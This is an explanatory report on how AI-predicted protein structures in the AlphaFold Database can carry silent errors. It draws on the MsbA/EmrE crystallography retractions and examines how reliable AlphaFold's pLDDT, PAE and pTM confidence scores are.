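# Detecting silent errors when AI-generated reference data becomes scientific infrastructure

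## Protein structures, the Protein Data Bank and the AlphaFold Database

Reference data are data that researchers look up and build on without deriving them again, such as the sequence of a gene or the shape of a protein. Until recently nearly all such data came from measurement, but artificial intelligence (AI) now produces some of them. The best-known example is the AlphaFold Database (AFDB), a free public collection of more than 240 million protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. Many of these predictions are very accurate, but some are wrong. The wrong ones include silent errors, which are entries that look well formed and that no routine check or quality score marks as doubtful. To understand how silent errors arise, a reader needs to know what a protein structure is, how experimenters determine one, and how AlphaFold predicts one.

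### Proteins and their shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. Biochemists call each link a residue. All residues contribute nearly the same few atoms to the chain's continuous backbone but differ in their side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from it. Some side chains carry an electric charge and others repel water. The forces between side chains, and between them and the surrounding water, pull most chains into a characteristic three-dimensional shape, the fold. Large proteins often consist of several domains, compact units that fold more or less independently and can move relative to one another. Many healthy proteins also have disordered regions, stretches of chain that never settle into a single shape.

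Structure matters because a protein's function depends on which atoms end up next to each other. When an enzyme folds, a few side chains that may be far apart along the chain come together to form a pocket that binds the molecule the enzyme acts on. Most drugs work by fitting into a pocket like this. A mutation that swaps one residue for another may be harmless at the protein's surface but disable the protein if it occurs in the core.

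The unit of length at this scale is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. A model that is off by 3 Å can have a recognisable fold and still put the wrong atoms in a binding pocket.

### How experimenters obtain a structure

The oldest method is X-ray crystallography, which yielded the first protein structures in the 1950s. The experimenter grows a crystal of the protein, passes X-rays through it and records the pattern of spots that the scattered rays form. The brightness of each spot gives the strength of one scattered wave, but the detector cannot record the wave's phase (where its crests lie relative to those of the other waves), which is needed to compute a picture. One common solution is molecular replacement. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) explains that this method needs no further experiment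 but does need a search model that closely resembles the target. Once the phases are available, a computer can calculate an electron density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the crystal's electrons lie. The crystallographer builds an atomic model into this map and refines it until the diffraction calculated from the model matches the measured pattern as closely as possible.

Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) needs no crystal. The experimenter freezes many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice and images them with an electron beam. Software then combines the pictures, which show the molecule from many angles, into a three-dimensional map. Finally, as in crystallography, a person or a program fits an atomic model into the map.

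Resolution measures how fine the detail in a map is, and a smaller number means a sharper map. At about 1.5 Å, individual atoms are distinguishable. At 3 Å, the backbone is usually clear, but placing the side chains takes some judgement. Cryo-EM maps better than 3.5 Å are now fairly common. Researchers worked out most of the nuclear pore complex, a huge gateway in the wall of the cell nucleus, by fitting AlphaFold models of the separate proteins into much coarser maps of 12 to 23 Å, in which no atom is visible.

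An experimental structure is therefore an interpretation of a map, and that interpretation is sometimes wrong. But the measurements are usually kept, so anyone who doubts the model can check it against them, whereas a predicted structure comes with no such measurements.

To compare two structures of the same protein, researchers lay one over the other as closely as possible and calculate the root-mean-square deviation, or r.m.s.d.:

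r.m.s.d. = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N]

Here d₁ to d_N are the distances between matching atoms, usually one backbone carbon atom per residue. The formula squares these distances, so a few badly placed residues can dominate the result, and some studies therefore leave out the worst 5%. Experimental structures of the same protein also differ from each other, with a median r.m.s.d. of 0.6 Å between two different crystal forms, according to Kovalevskiy and colleagues.

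Experimenters have deposited their structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) since 1971. An international consortium, the Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), manages the PDB, which now holds more than 250,000 structures (Rose, Brown and colleagues, 2026, *RCSB protein data Bank*). Each one may have taken months or years of work. In 2021, experimental structures covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*).

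### How AlphaFold turns a sequence into coordinates

The biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued that each amino-acid sequence adopts a specific structure, which raised the question of whether scientists could calculate the structure from the sequence alone. Since 1994, the recurring CASP contest has tested such predictions on proteins whose experimental structures are still unpublished. AlphaFold 2, from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), won the 2020 round by a wide margin. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported a median backbone error of 0.96 Å for AlphaFold 2, excluding the worst 5% of residues, and 2.8 Å for the next-best method.

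AlphaFold 2 starts by searching sequence databases for evolutionary relatives of the target protein. It lines them up in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one protein per row and one position of the chain per column. Residues that touch tend to evolve together, because when one mutates, a matching change in the other often keeps the protein working. Columns that vary together therefore suggest that two positions are close in space. AlphaFold 2 can also use known structures of related proteins as templates.

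A neural network that Jumper and colleagues call the Evoformer then refines two tables, exchanging information between them in every layer. One table represents the alignment. The other has a cell for every pair of residues and comes to encode their spatial relationship. The pair table must also be geometrically consistent, because the distances from residue A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C. The network therefore updates each pair using the other pairs that form triangles with it.

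Next, a structure module treats each residue as a small rigid body, unattached to the others. All the residues start at the same point with the same orientation, and the module moves and turns them step by step to form a backbone, then sets the side-chain angles. The network feeds its result back through itself several times. At the end, a conventional physics program adjusts the atoms to remove impossible bond lengths and collisions. Jumper and colleagues found that this last step does not make the predicted structure more accurate, so clean geometry in a finished file is weak evidence that the fold is right.

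AlphaFold provides two estimates of its own error along with the coordinates. pLDDT is a score for each residue, and PAE is an estimated error in ångströms for each pair of residues. The file gives a position for every residue regardless of its score, even in disordered regions, which tend to appear as long, loose loops.

AlphaFold 2's training data came mainly from the PDB but already included AI predictions. Its developers ran a trained version of the network on about 350,000 sequences of unknown structure, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained the network again from scratch on a mixture of these and the experimental structures.

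For 215 structures that crystallographers had solved without molecular replacement, probably because earlier models had not worked, the median r.m.s.d. between AlphaFold 2's prediction and experiment was 1.0 Å. That is slightly worse than the 0.6 Å between two crystal forms of the same protein, but a median is little guide to the worst cases. AlphaFold 2 also normally gives one shape for a protein that may have several, and it leaves out the metal ions and small molecules that many proteins hold, even where it places the surrounding side chains correctly.

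AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, extended prediction to whole assemblies of proteins with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. It relies less on the alignment, and a simpler network, the Pairformer, replaces the Evoformer. The structure module is replaced by a diffusion model, which starts from randomly scattered atoms and removes the noise in steps, much as image generators do. The AFDB, however, uses predictions from AlphaFold 2 and its extension for complexes, AlphaFold-Multimer. Outside groups contributing predictions must also have used AlphaFold 2, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets*.

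### The growth of the AlphaFold Database

Google DeepMind generated most of the predictions in the AlphaFold Database, and EMBL-EBI, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory's bioinformatics institute, publishes them. Most entries correspond to a sequence in UniProt, the standard public database of protein sequences. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) describes the early releases. The database opened in July 2021 with about 360,000 structures from humans and other much-studied organisms. It added most of Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that human curators have reviewed, in December 2021, and the proteins of organisms important to global health in January 2022. In July 2022 the partners added most of the rest of UniProt, which brought the total to more than 214 million. They left out viral proteins, chains of fewer than 16 residues and, for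 most of the collection, chains of more than 1,280 residues.

The AFDB fell several years behind UniProt, which kept changing. Version 6 realigned the two in October 2025. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* list 241,070,489 structures in version 6, most with the same coordinates as in version 4.

The collection has since also gained new kinds of predictions. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* reports that in March 2026 the partners, now with NVIDIA and Seoul National University, added 1.7 million predicted complexes of two identical chains, selected for high confidence from some 30 million they had calculated. Outside groups have supplied over 17 million bacterial predictions and more than 435,000 viral ones, which begin to fill the old gap. In September 2026, the front page of Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*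 listed over 260 million predictions in total, roughly a thousand for every experimental structure in the PDB.

Some collections are larger than the AFDB. The ESM Metagenomic Atlas, built with a different prediction system, covers 600 million sequences, and *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports on a successor that goes well beyond the AFDB. The AFDB matters more for this report because so much else draws on it.

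### Why the database counts as infrastructure

The AlphaFold Database is widely used. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,501,953 users of its website. In March 2026, EMBL gave a lower figure of 3.4 million users in 190 countries, presumably because it counted them differently.

Software and other databases also use the AFDB, often without anyone deciding to consult a prediction. Anyone with the right hardware could run AlphaFold themselves, but computing a structure can take hours, while looking up a stored one takes seconds. Varadi and colleagues add that resources such as UniProt could not build the predictions into their own pages without a stored set. UniProt now does this, as do Ensembl (genomes), InterPro (protein families), MobiDB (disordered protein regions) and GeneCards (human genes), so a biologist who has never visited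 the AFDB may well have looked at one of its models.

Other databases and software also draw on the AFDB. The Encyclopedia of Domains has divided AFDB models into more than 361 million domains, which the AFDB displays beside the original structures. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* that programs such as FoldX and Missense3D use AFDB models to estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein. The molecular viewers ChimeraX and Jalview also link to the database.

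Structural biologists also use the predictions in experimental work. MrBUMP and MrParse, two programs that prepare search models for molecular replacement, fetch structures from the AFDB with little user input. Coot, a program many structural biologists use to build models, can import them. LORESTR, a pipeline for refining crystal structures from low-resolution data, downloads them automatically and uses them to keep the new model's shape plausible. The measurements still affect the result, but the poorer the data, the more of the final model comes from the prediction.

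Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a case that shows how well the AFDB can work. Researchers studying Mce1, a protein complex that carries lipids in mycobacteria, found a component in their cryo-EM map that they could not identify. They traced its backbone, searched the AFDB for a protein of similar shape, and found LucB. They then confirmed experimentally that LucB purifies with the rest of the complex. Most automatic uses of the database don't include an experimental check like this.

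### Experimental and theoretical models in the PDB

The PDB had to decide how to handle predicted structures long before AlphaFold. For years it accepted theoretical models, which researchers built on a computer, for example by analogy with a related protein. On 1 July 2002 the PDB moved these models out of the main archive into a separate area, and according to RCSB PDB's *Access to Legacy Theoretical Models*, its statistics do not count them.

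In November 2005, a workshop of structural and computational biologists recommended going further, and in August 2006 the consortium announced the new rule. wwPDB (2006) stated that from 15 October the archive would accept only coordinates "substantially determined by experimental measurements" on actual specimens. Between the announcement and that date, depositors could still submit theoretical models, but staff would not validate or process them, according to PDBj (2008), the consortium's Japanese branch. A separate repository, ModelArchive, later took on structures without an experimental basis.

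The rule is still in force, though the word "substantially" allows mixed cases. Since 2024 the PDB has included integrative structures, which combine several kinds of evidence and may use an AFDB model as a starting point.

The separation is looser on the web. RCSB PDB, the consortium's American data centre, runs RCSB.org, where many researchers look up PDB entries. In 2022 the site began to show about a million predicted models beside the experimental ones, nearly all of them from the AFDB. The predictions remain outside the archive, and the site marks experimental structures with a dark-blue flask and predicted ones with a light-blue computer screen. At the launch, searches returned only experimental structures unless the user moved a switch marked "Include CSM" (computed structure model), and the search page that Rose and colleagues presented in July 2026 still has the switch. RCSB PDB's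 *Computed Structure Models and RCSB.org* advises that experimental structures are likely to be more accurate.

These safeguards help a person looking at the page more than a program reading a file. AFDB models come in the same formats as PDB entries. In the older format, the pLDDT score is stored in the column that holds the B-factor in a crystal structure's file. The B-factor measures how blurred an atom's position is, so a high value is a reason for caution, whereas a high pLDDT is a reason for trust. The main crystallography packages, CCP4 and PHENIX, now convert pLDDT to B-factors on import. A script written for experimental files and never adapted will mistake high confidence for high uncertainty, and the values won't necessarily cause an error.

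## What makes an error silent

Most mistakes in a large collection of data do limited harm, because something gives users a reason to doubt them. A value is impossible, a quality score is low, or two records of the same thing disagree. With a silent error, users have no such reason. A wrong entry is a silent error if three conditions hold:

- The entry is well formed. The file opens normally, and the structure in it has sensible bond lengths and no colliding atoms.
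- Its quality indicators do not flag the fault. The scores that come with the entry fall in the range that users normally accept.
- The user has no cheap access to the truth. Finding it would take a new experiment, or data and expertise that the user does not have.

Suppose a chemist wants to know which residues line an enzyme's pocket. She looks up a predicted structure, sees high confidence scores throughout, and picks a residue to mutate. But one strand of the model is shifted by one residue, so in the real enzyme the residue she picked points away from the pocket. The mutation changes nothing, and she wrongly concludes that this part of the pocket is unimportant.

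Whether an error is silent depends partly on what other data are available to check it against. A wrong entry for an enzyme's structure becomes easy to catch if a laboratory later measures the structure and deposits it.

### Problems that resemble a silent error

The chemist could also make errors that need other remedies. *On vital aid* (Kleywegt, 2009) divides experimental errors into random, systematic and gross ones. Random errors come from noise. If three laboratories each place an atom 0.2 Å from its true position, in different directions, the average will probably be closer to the true position than any one of the three. Systematic errors come from a bias that affects every repetition in the same way, so averaging doesn't remove them. Gross errors are blunders, such as an undetected mistake or a faulty instrument. Systematic and gross errors can both be silent.

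A flagged entry is different because the user has a warning. If the database gives the pocket a pLDDT of 35 and the chemist uses it anyway, she may be misled just as badly, but better training or a clearer display could have prevented the mistake.

An outdated entry was right when it was created. For example, curators might discover that the recorded sequence of an enzyme is missing the first 30 residues and correct it in UniProt, while a structure database keeps its model of the shorter chain. Anyone who compares the two sequences will see the mismatch in seconds.

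Fraud can meet all three conditions. Someone might invent diffraction measurements for the enzyme and deposit a structure that fits them. The harm to the chemist is the same, but a forger knows the data are false and can adjust them until the usual checks pass. Kleywegt warns that validation is not fraud detection, which needs its own methods and a very low rate of false accusations.

Finally, an entry can be correct and still not answer the user's question. A structure might accurately show an enzyme with its pocket closed, while a chemist using that structure is designing a drug that binds only when the pocket is open. Correcting the database would not help her, because nothing in the entry is wrong.

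### MsbA and EmrE: how a swapped sign produced a readable map

A well-documented case from structural biology involved no AI. Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published crystal structures of two bacterial transporters, proteins that carry other molecules across the cell membrane. MsbA carries lipids, and EmrE pumps out drugs. The group published five structures in five papers, three of them in *Science*, and all five structures were wrong. In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, Jeffrey (2009) reconstructed what went wrong.

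To find the missing phases, the group soaked compounds of osmium, mercury or arsenic into the crystals. The spots in a diffraction pattern come in pairs, which correspond to X-rays striking the same layers of atoms from opposite sides. Normally both spots in a pair are equally bright. At suitable wavelengths, heavy atoms make one slightly brighter than the other, and crystallographers call the gap the anomalous difference:

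ΔF = |F⁺| − |F⁻|

Here |F⁺| and |F⁻| are the strengths of the two scattered waves. An in-house program, whose source code was unavailable, converted brightness into wave strength and swapped the two values in each pair, so every ΔF kept its size but changed sign.

One might expect such a fault to produce nonsense. Wang, Wlodawer and Dauter (2007), in *What happens when the signs of anomalous differences … are inverted?*, explain why it need not. The anomalous difference depends on the phases approximately as follows:

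ΔF ≈ 2F″ sin(φ − φ_A)

F″ is the strength of the heavy atoms' anomalous scattering, φ is the unknown phase of the wave from the whole crystal, and φ_A is the phase of the wave from the heavy atoms alone.

The calculation first locates the heavy atoms using only the sizes of the differences, so the swapped signs don't affect this step. It always leaves two candidates, the true arrangement and its mirror image (strictly, its inversion through a point), which fit the data equally well. The crystallographer tries both and keeps the one that gives a readable map.

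Choosing the mirror image changes φ_A to −φ_A. If the signs of the differences are also wrong, the equation still balances, with −φ in place of φ, because sin(−φ + φ_A) = −sin(φ − φ_A). Reversing every phase in this way moves the electron density at each point r to the opposite point −r. The result is a mirror image of the correct map. Wang and colleagues worked out all four combinations:

| Heavy-atom arrangement | Signs of ΔF | Resulting map |
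|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Mirror image | Correct | Mirror image in negative density, unusable |
| Correct | Swapped | Correct shape in negative density, unusable |
| Mirror image | Swapped | Mirror image in positive density, readable |

Trying both arrangements therefore protects against a wrong choice only if the signs are right. If they are wrong, the crystallographer will choose the mirror-image arrangement, because only that one yields a readable map. For the first MsbA crystal, there may have been no choice. Wang and colleagues point out that it had two osmium atoms in each repeating unit, and a pair of equal atoms is its own mirror image. Swapping the signs would then have been enough to mirror the map.

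Jeffrey tested how clearly the usual statistics would show the fault. He took good data from two unrelated proteins, swapped the signs with a small program, and ran the original and altered versions through the same standard software. For the first protein, measured at 1.8 Å, a correlation that crystallographers use to judge success was 73.5% with the correct signs and 73.6% with the swapped ones. For the second, at 3.8 Å, it was 64.8% and 64.3%. The rejected heavy-atom arrangements scored between 53% and 60%, so the statistic could detect a wrong arrangement, but not when the signs were also wrong.

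A short formula expresses how much reassurance a passed check should give:

odds of being correct after a pass = odds before × P(pass if correct) / P(pass if wrong)

If wrong entries usually fail a check, passing it is strong evidence that an entry is correct. Data with swapped signs were about as likely to pass as correct data, so good phasing statistics barely changed the odds that the structure was right. Running more checks on the same altered data would not have helped much. Jeffrey found that maps calculated to confirm the heavy-atom positions showed clear peaks at the mirrored positions.

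Sign errors are still common in public archives. *Validation of helical symmetry parameters in the EMDB* examined an archive of cryo-EM maps and found that the most frequent mistake in the recorded helix parameters was a wrong sign for the twist. The study compared each recorded value with its map, which exposes mismatches but would miss a mirrored map whose recorded twist had been mirrored to match.

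### Building and scoring the wrong model

The helices in the mirrored map still gave a clue to the error. Organisms build proteins from amino acids of one handedness, which makes alpha helices, the most common kind of helix in proteins, right-handed. In a mirrored map they are left-handed. This should be obvious at 1.8 Å, and Jeffrey could still see it at 3.8 Å. When he recalculated the second protein's map at 4.5 Å, the resolution of the first MsbA structure, the handedness became very hard to make out.

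Another laboratory had the same fault and caught it. In December 2006, a crystallographer signing as John told a mailing list that staff at an X-ray facility had once changed detectors without updating the geometry files, which swapped the pairs. His student built a model that followed the map, but it failed a routine geometry check because its helices had the wrong hand, and swapping the pairs back fixed the problem.

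Chang's group instead built normal, right-handed helices into left-handed density. A geometry check could no longer reveal the fault, because the group had imposed acceptable geometry on the model. The density for the loops between helices was also broken, and the group connected the helices incorrectly.

A model built this way fits the measurements poorly. Crystallographers express the misfit as a percentage, the R factor, and also calculate a free R from measurements kept out of the fitting. Lower is better for both. The first MsbA model had an R of 38% and a free R of 45%. Among PDB structures of similar resolution at the end of 2007, free R averaged 33% and ranged from 22% to 45%, so MsbA was at the top of the range.

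The group attributed the misfit to disorder in the crystal. They replaced the single model with 16 overlapping copies and refined them together, which is a legitimate way to represent a molecule that moves. Here the copies let the atoms spread out to cover density of the wrong shape, and gave the software 16 times as many coordinates to adjust with no more measurements to constrain them. Free R fell to 38% and R to 27%, but the gap between them widened from 7 to 11 points, a symptom of overfitting.

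The choice of test data probably made the models look even better. The repeating unit of the first crystal held eight copies of MsbA, and similar copies produce related measurements. The group picked its test measurements at random, so many of them were closely related to measurements used for fitting. Picking whole bands of resolution reduces this leakage, though Jeffrey says its effect on free R is hard to quantify. The group also left out the weakest measurements for three of the five structures. In the corrected MsbA structures, the same omission discards up to 32% of the data and lowers the R factors by up to 4 points.

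Jeffrey's comparison of the wrong structures with their later corrections shows that the final figures gave little sign of the errors. The gap between free R and R is in brackets.

| Structure | Free R, wrong model | Free R, corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| MsbA from *E. coli* | 38% (11) | 31% (3) |
| MsbA from *Salmonella* | 33% (5) | 36% (2) |
| EmrE with a bound molecule | 35% (7) | 36% (3) |
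| EmrE alone | 35% (3) | 36% (2) |

In three of the four pairs, the wrong model has the better free R. Differences in resolution complicate most of these comparisons, but not the *Salmonella* one, where both structures are at 4.2 Å. The gap between R and free R is wider in every wrong model, so the figures did provide some evidence of the errors, though only in EmrE is the difference as small as one point.

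The later structures seemed to confirm the earlier ones. Each had its own experimental phases, but Jeffrey concludes that the layout of the previous models biased how the group read each new map. The software fault also affected the work on both proteins. The five papers therefore shared a source of error and, in part, an interpretation.

Even comparing the model with a known structure would have been misleading. Part of MsbA resembles a domain of another protein, HisP, whose structure was already known. In *Salmonella* MsbA, the wrong model matched HisP slightly better than the corrected one, with an r.m.s.d. of 1.3 Å over 195 residues compared with 1.5 Å over 176. Jeffrey suspects that knowing about the resemblance influenced how the builders made the model.

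### How the errors came to light

Some evidence against the structures was available from the start. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of transporters, told Gawrylewski in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". A cryo-EM structure of EmrE was published in 2003, before the first X-ray paper, and both X-ray models were completely different from it, as Korkhov and Tate (2009) note in *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE*.

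Outsiders didn't have enough data to settle the matter. According to Kleywegt, the group deposited only one backbone atom per residue for the first structure, and experimental data for only one of the five. Tom Terwilliger, a developer of phasing software, wrote on the mailing list in 2006 that others could have found the problem if the anomalous data had been public.

Meanwhile, researchers treated the structures as a standard for judging other evidence. The five papers received 729 citations. *And the second shall be first* (Petsko, 2007) reports that several scientists could not publish results that contradicted the structures, and that at least one was denied a grant for the same reason. Reviewers took the disagreement as a fault in these scientists' data, when it was evidence that the structures were wrong.

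In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher published the structure of Sav1866, a relative of MsbA. The structure agreed with the biochemical evidence and differed sharply from Chang's model. Chang then traced the fault to the program, which he told Gawrylewski he had never thought to question. On 22 December, Chang, Roth and colleagues (2006) published *Retraction* in *Science*. In a passage that Petsko quotes, they admit that multi-copy refinement had given "reasonable refinement values for the wrong structures".

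Wang and colleagues believed that a crystallographer should normally be able to spot swapped signs early, when interpreting the map. The free R of 45% was also a warning. In Jeffrey's view, getting that figure into a publishable range seems to have mattered more than carefully checking how well the model fitted the density. The group could therefore have detected the error, but for a biologist who downloaded the finished coordinates, it met all three conditions for a silent error.

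The corrected structures appeared in late 2007. The new model of EmrE with a bound molecule fits the cryo-EM map very well. But Korkhov and Tate think the working protein does not adopt the shape shown in the corrected model of EmrE alone. That model could mislead someone studying how EmrE transports drugs, even though the crystallography is now sound.

### When one model produces millions of entries

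Specialists knew MsbA well enough to distrust its structure. Petsko argues that agreement with existing knowledge of a molecule is the only reliable test of a structure. For most entries in the AFDB, nobody has done the experiments that this test requires. Few proteins have a specialist like Higgins to notice that something looks wrong, and fewer have someone like Locher working on a close relative.

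The entries also have a common source. A faulty program in Chang's laboratory affected five structures, whereas a fault in AlphaFold, or in the software around it, can affect the entries for every protein of a certain kind. Related entries will then agree with one another, as Chang's structures did, and a user may mistake the agreement for confirmation. Once someone has identified the common cause, however, the database's managers can search for all the affected entries and recompute them together, as they could after a software fault in 2022.

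The greatest difference is that an AFDB entry has no raw data to reanalyze. Chang's group still had its measurements, so it could calculate the right maps once it had corrected the signs. Running AlphaFold again on the same inputs will largely reproduce the same mistake.

Dauter, Wlodawer and colleagues (2014), in *Avoidable errors in deposited macromolecular structures*, argue that judging a model takes two kinds of evidence: how well it fits the measured density, and how plausible it is given what chemists already know. The MsbA model had plausible geometry but did not fit the density. A predicted structure has no density to fit, so only plausibility remains, and AlphaFold learned what a plausible protein looks like from the same archive that supplies the standards. Its confidence scores are a further estimate, but they come from the same network that placed the atoms.

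## What AlphaFold's confidence scores measure and how well they hold up

Most users judge an AFDB entry by AlphaFold's estimates of its error. Each estimate predicts how closely the predicted structure would match an experimental one in a particular comparison, so a high score is evidence only against the kinds of error that comparison can detect.

### lDDT and pLDDT

pLDDT is based on the local distance difference test, or lDDT. Mariani, Biasini and colleagues (2013) proposed the test in *lDDT* as an alternative to the r.m.s.d., which depends on how the model is laid over the experimental structure. If a protein has two domains and the model sets them at a slightly different angle, no single overlay fits both, so the model gets a bad result even if each domain is good. lDDT needs no overlay because it compares distances within the model with the same distances within the experimental structure.

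To score residue i, a program finds every other residue whose Cα atom (the backbone carbon that carries the side chain) lies within 15 Å of residue i's Cα in the experimental structure. It checks how far each of these distances differs in the model, works out the share that agree to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four shares:

lDDT_i = 100 × (f₀.₅ + f₁ + f₂ + f₄) / 4

f_t = (neighbours j with |d_ij in model − d_ij in experiment| < t) / (all neighbours of i)

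Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours, and 12 of the distances agree to within 0.5 Å, 16 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å. These shares average 0.825, so the residue's lDDT is 82.5. Even a model with the wrong fold scores above zero. When Mariani and colleagues put protein sequences onto the backbones of unrelated folds, the median score was 20.

lDDT can include every atom, but AlphaFold 2 uses the version with Cα atoms only. pLDDT is the network's prediction of that version for a protein whose true structure it does not have, so it contains no direct estimate of where the side chains are. They do tend to be right where the backbone is right. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues chose 90 as the cut-off for high accuracy because, above it, 80% of side chains in a test set left the backbone at the correct angle. Above 70, the backbone is generally correct. They advise reading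 long stretches below 50 as a prediction of disorder and ignoring the coordinates.

### PAE, pTM and ipTM

The other scores cover longer distances. EMBL-EBI's *PAE* defines predicted aligned error as the expected error in the position of residue X, in ångströms, if the predicted and true structures were aligned on residue Y. Websites usually show these values as a square heat map. According to UCSF RBVI's *AlphaFold Error Estimates*, a guide from the developers of the ChimeraX viewer, values run from 0 to 35 Å, and values below 5 Å between residues in two different domains indicate confidence in how the domains are placed relative to each other.

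pTM condenses this table into one number between 0 and 1. It predicts the TM-score, an older measure of how well two whole structures match:

TM-score = (1/L) × Σ 1 / [1 + (d_i/d₀)²]

L is the number of residues, d_i is the distance between residue i's positions in the two structures after the best overlay, and d₀ is a scale that grows with chain length (about 5 Å for 200 residues). A residue in the right place adds nearly 1 to the sum and one that is far off adds nearly 0, so a few bad residues cannot dominate the score as they do the r.m.s.d. A TM-score above 0.5 usually means that two structures share a fold. AlphaFold calculates pTM by replacing the distances with its own predicted errors.

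ipTM is the version for complexes and uses only pairs of residues in different chains. It is hard to interpret as a probability that the chains really bind in the predicted way. Badonyi and Toth‐Petroczy (2026), in *A simple probabilistic AlphaFold interaction score*, point out that ipTM also changes with the total length of the chains, especially when they have long disordered regions away from the interface. Several groups have proposed replacements, such as ipSAE.

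Users need more than pLDDT because it can be high for every residue even when a model's domains are wrongly placed relative to each other. Suppose a protein has two domains of 150 residues each, and AlphaFold predicts the inside of both perfectly but attaches the second at the wrong angle, which puts its residues about 20 Å from their true positions. A residue in the middle of either domain has all its neighbours in the same domain, so every distance is right and its lDDT is 100. A residue facing the gap might have 30 neighbours, two of them across the gap. Even if both of those distances are off by more than 4 Å, its lDDT is 28/30, or 93. An accurate pLDDT would therefore be above 90 for every residue, and the AFDB's viewer would colour the whole model dark blue, for very high confidence. Yet with the first domain superimposed on its true position, the model's r.m.s.d. is about 14 Å. A chemist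 designing a drug for the cleft between the domains would be working from the wrong shape.

Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI recommend pLDDT for judging confidence within a single domain. PAE should reveal a misplaced domain, with values near 20 Å for pairs of residues in different domains. But PAE comes in a separate file, so a program that reads only the coordinate file gets pLDDT without PAE. The long-range scores can also be wrong. *Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality* (Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin, 2024) cites an analysis from the 2022 CASP round in which up to a third of the models with a pTM above 0.8 had the wrong domain orientation.

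### How the network learns its scores

AlphaFold 2 learns to estimate its own error by training on proteins with known structures. For each training example, the software compares the predicted structure with the experimental one and calculates the true lDDT of every residue. A small network at the end of the structure module learns to predict which range that value falls in, using the final internal description of each residue. In a later round of training, Jumper and colleagues added the pairwise error prediction, which is computed from the final table of residue pairs and used to calculate pTM.

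The structure module uses these same internal descriptions to place the atoms. They often contain signs of a poor prediction, which is why the scores work as well as they do. But if a misleading alignment produces a clear but wrong description, the network has no separate evidence that could lower the score.

A score is calibrated if the accuracy observed at each level matches the accuracy stated. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues tested pLDDT on 2.76 million residues from structures released after the cut-off for AlphaFold's training data. The best-fitting line was:

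true lDDT = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9

Residues with a pLDDT of 90 had a true lDDT of about 89 on average, so the scores were very well calibrated. Jumper and colleagues found nearly the same linear fit for whole chains. The correlation between pLDDT and true lDDT was 0.73 for residues and 0.76 for chains. pLDDT therefore accounts for about 58% of the variation in accuracy between chains (0.76² ≈ 0.58), and individual chains can lie well above or below the fitted line.

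If those deviations were random, a user could treat them as noise. They may instead cluster in particular kinds of protein, which calibration on average does not rule out. For all entries with the same score s:

average accuracy at s = Σ (share of class c at s) × (average accuracy of class c at s)

Good calibration ensures only that scores are right on average across all residues, so they can still be wrong for a particular class of protein. Imagine 1,000 residues that all have a pLDDT of 95. Of these, 950 belong to ordinary proteins and have a true average lDDT of 96.5, while 50 belong to an unusual class and have a true average of 66.5. The overall average is exactly 95, but the score is 28.5 points too high for the unusual class. Training does little to prevent this, because a rare class contributes little to the total error that training reduces. If the unusual class made up half of the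 high-scoring residues in some organism, the true average for those residues would be 81.5, even though their pLDDT would still be 95.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated for a class of proteins that AlphaFold predicts poorly, as long as the scores are low too. Jumper and colleagues found that predictions become much worse when the alignment holds fewer than about 30 sequences, and Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that they are also much worse for regions that mostly touch other chains. The two fits above pool all kinds of protein, so they cannot show whether the scores fall in these two cases.

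Edmunds and colleagues evaluated confidence scores for models of single chains and complexes from the 2022 CASP round. For single chains, pLDDT correlated with true lDDT at 0.97 and showed no tendency to be too high, though the targets probably varied more in difficulty than a typical sample, which raises a correlation. For complexes, the correlation was only 0.67 for pLDDT and 0.70 for pTM. pTM overestimated some poor models by as much as 0.65 and underestimated many good ones by as much as 0.32. These errors partly cancelled out, so a statistical test found no overall tendency for pTM to be too high. The overestimates do more harm because they make poor models look usable.

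### Predictions against density maps

All these studies treat the deposited structure as correct. But where a density map is blurred, the deposited model is partly guesswork, and some specialists argued that AlphaFold's prediction might be more accurate. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* by comparing both the predictions and the deposited models with the experimental maps.

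The team needed maps made without using the deposited models, so they solved the 215 crystal structures mentioned earlier again from the archived diffraction data. An automatic procedure used AlphaFold predictions as search models and rebuilt each structure in repeated rounds. The team kept the 102 maps whose rebuilt models had a free R of 30% or lower. Any bias left in these maps should favour AlphaFold, since its predictions supplied the starting phases.

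The deposited models still fitted much better. Their correlation with the maps, where 1 is a perfect fit, averaged 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. Part of the gap came from predictions that were slightly bent or had a domain out of place. To measure this, the team shifted each atom by a smoothed average of the displacements around it, which removes gradual distortion but keeps local differences. This raised the predictions' average to 0.67.

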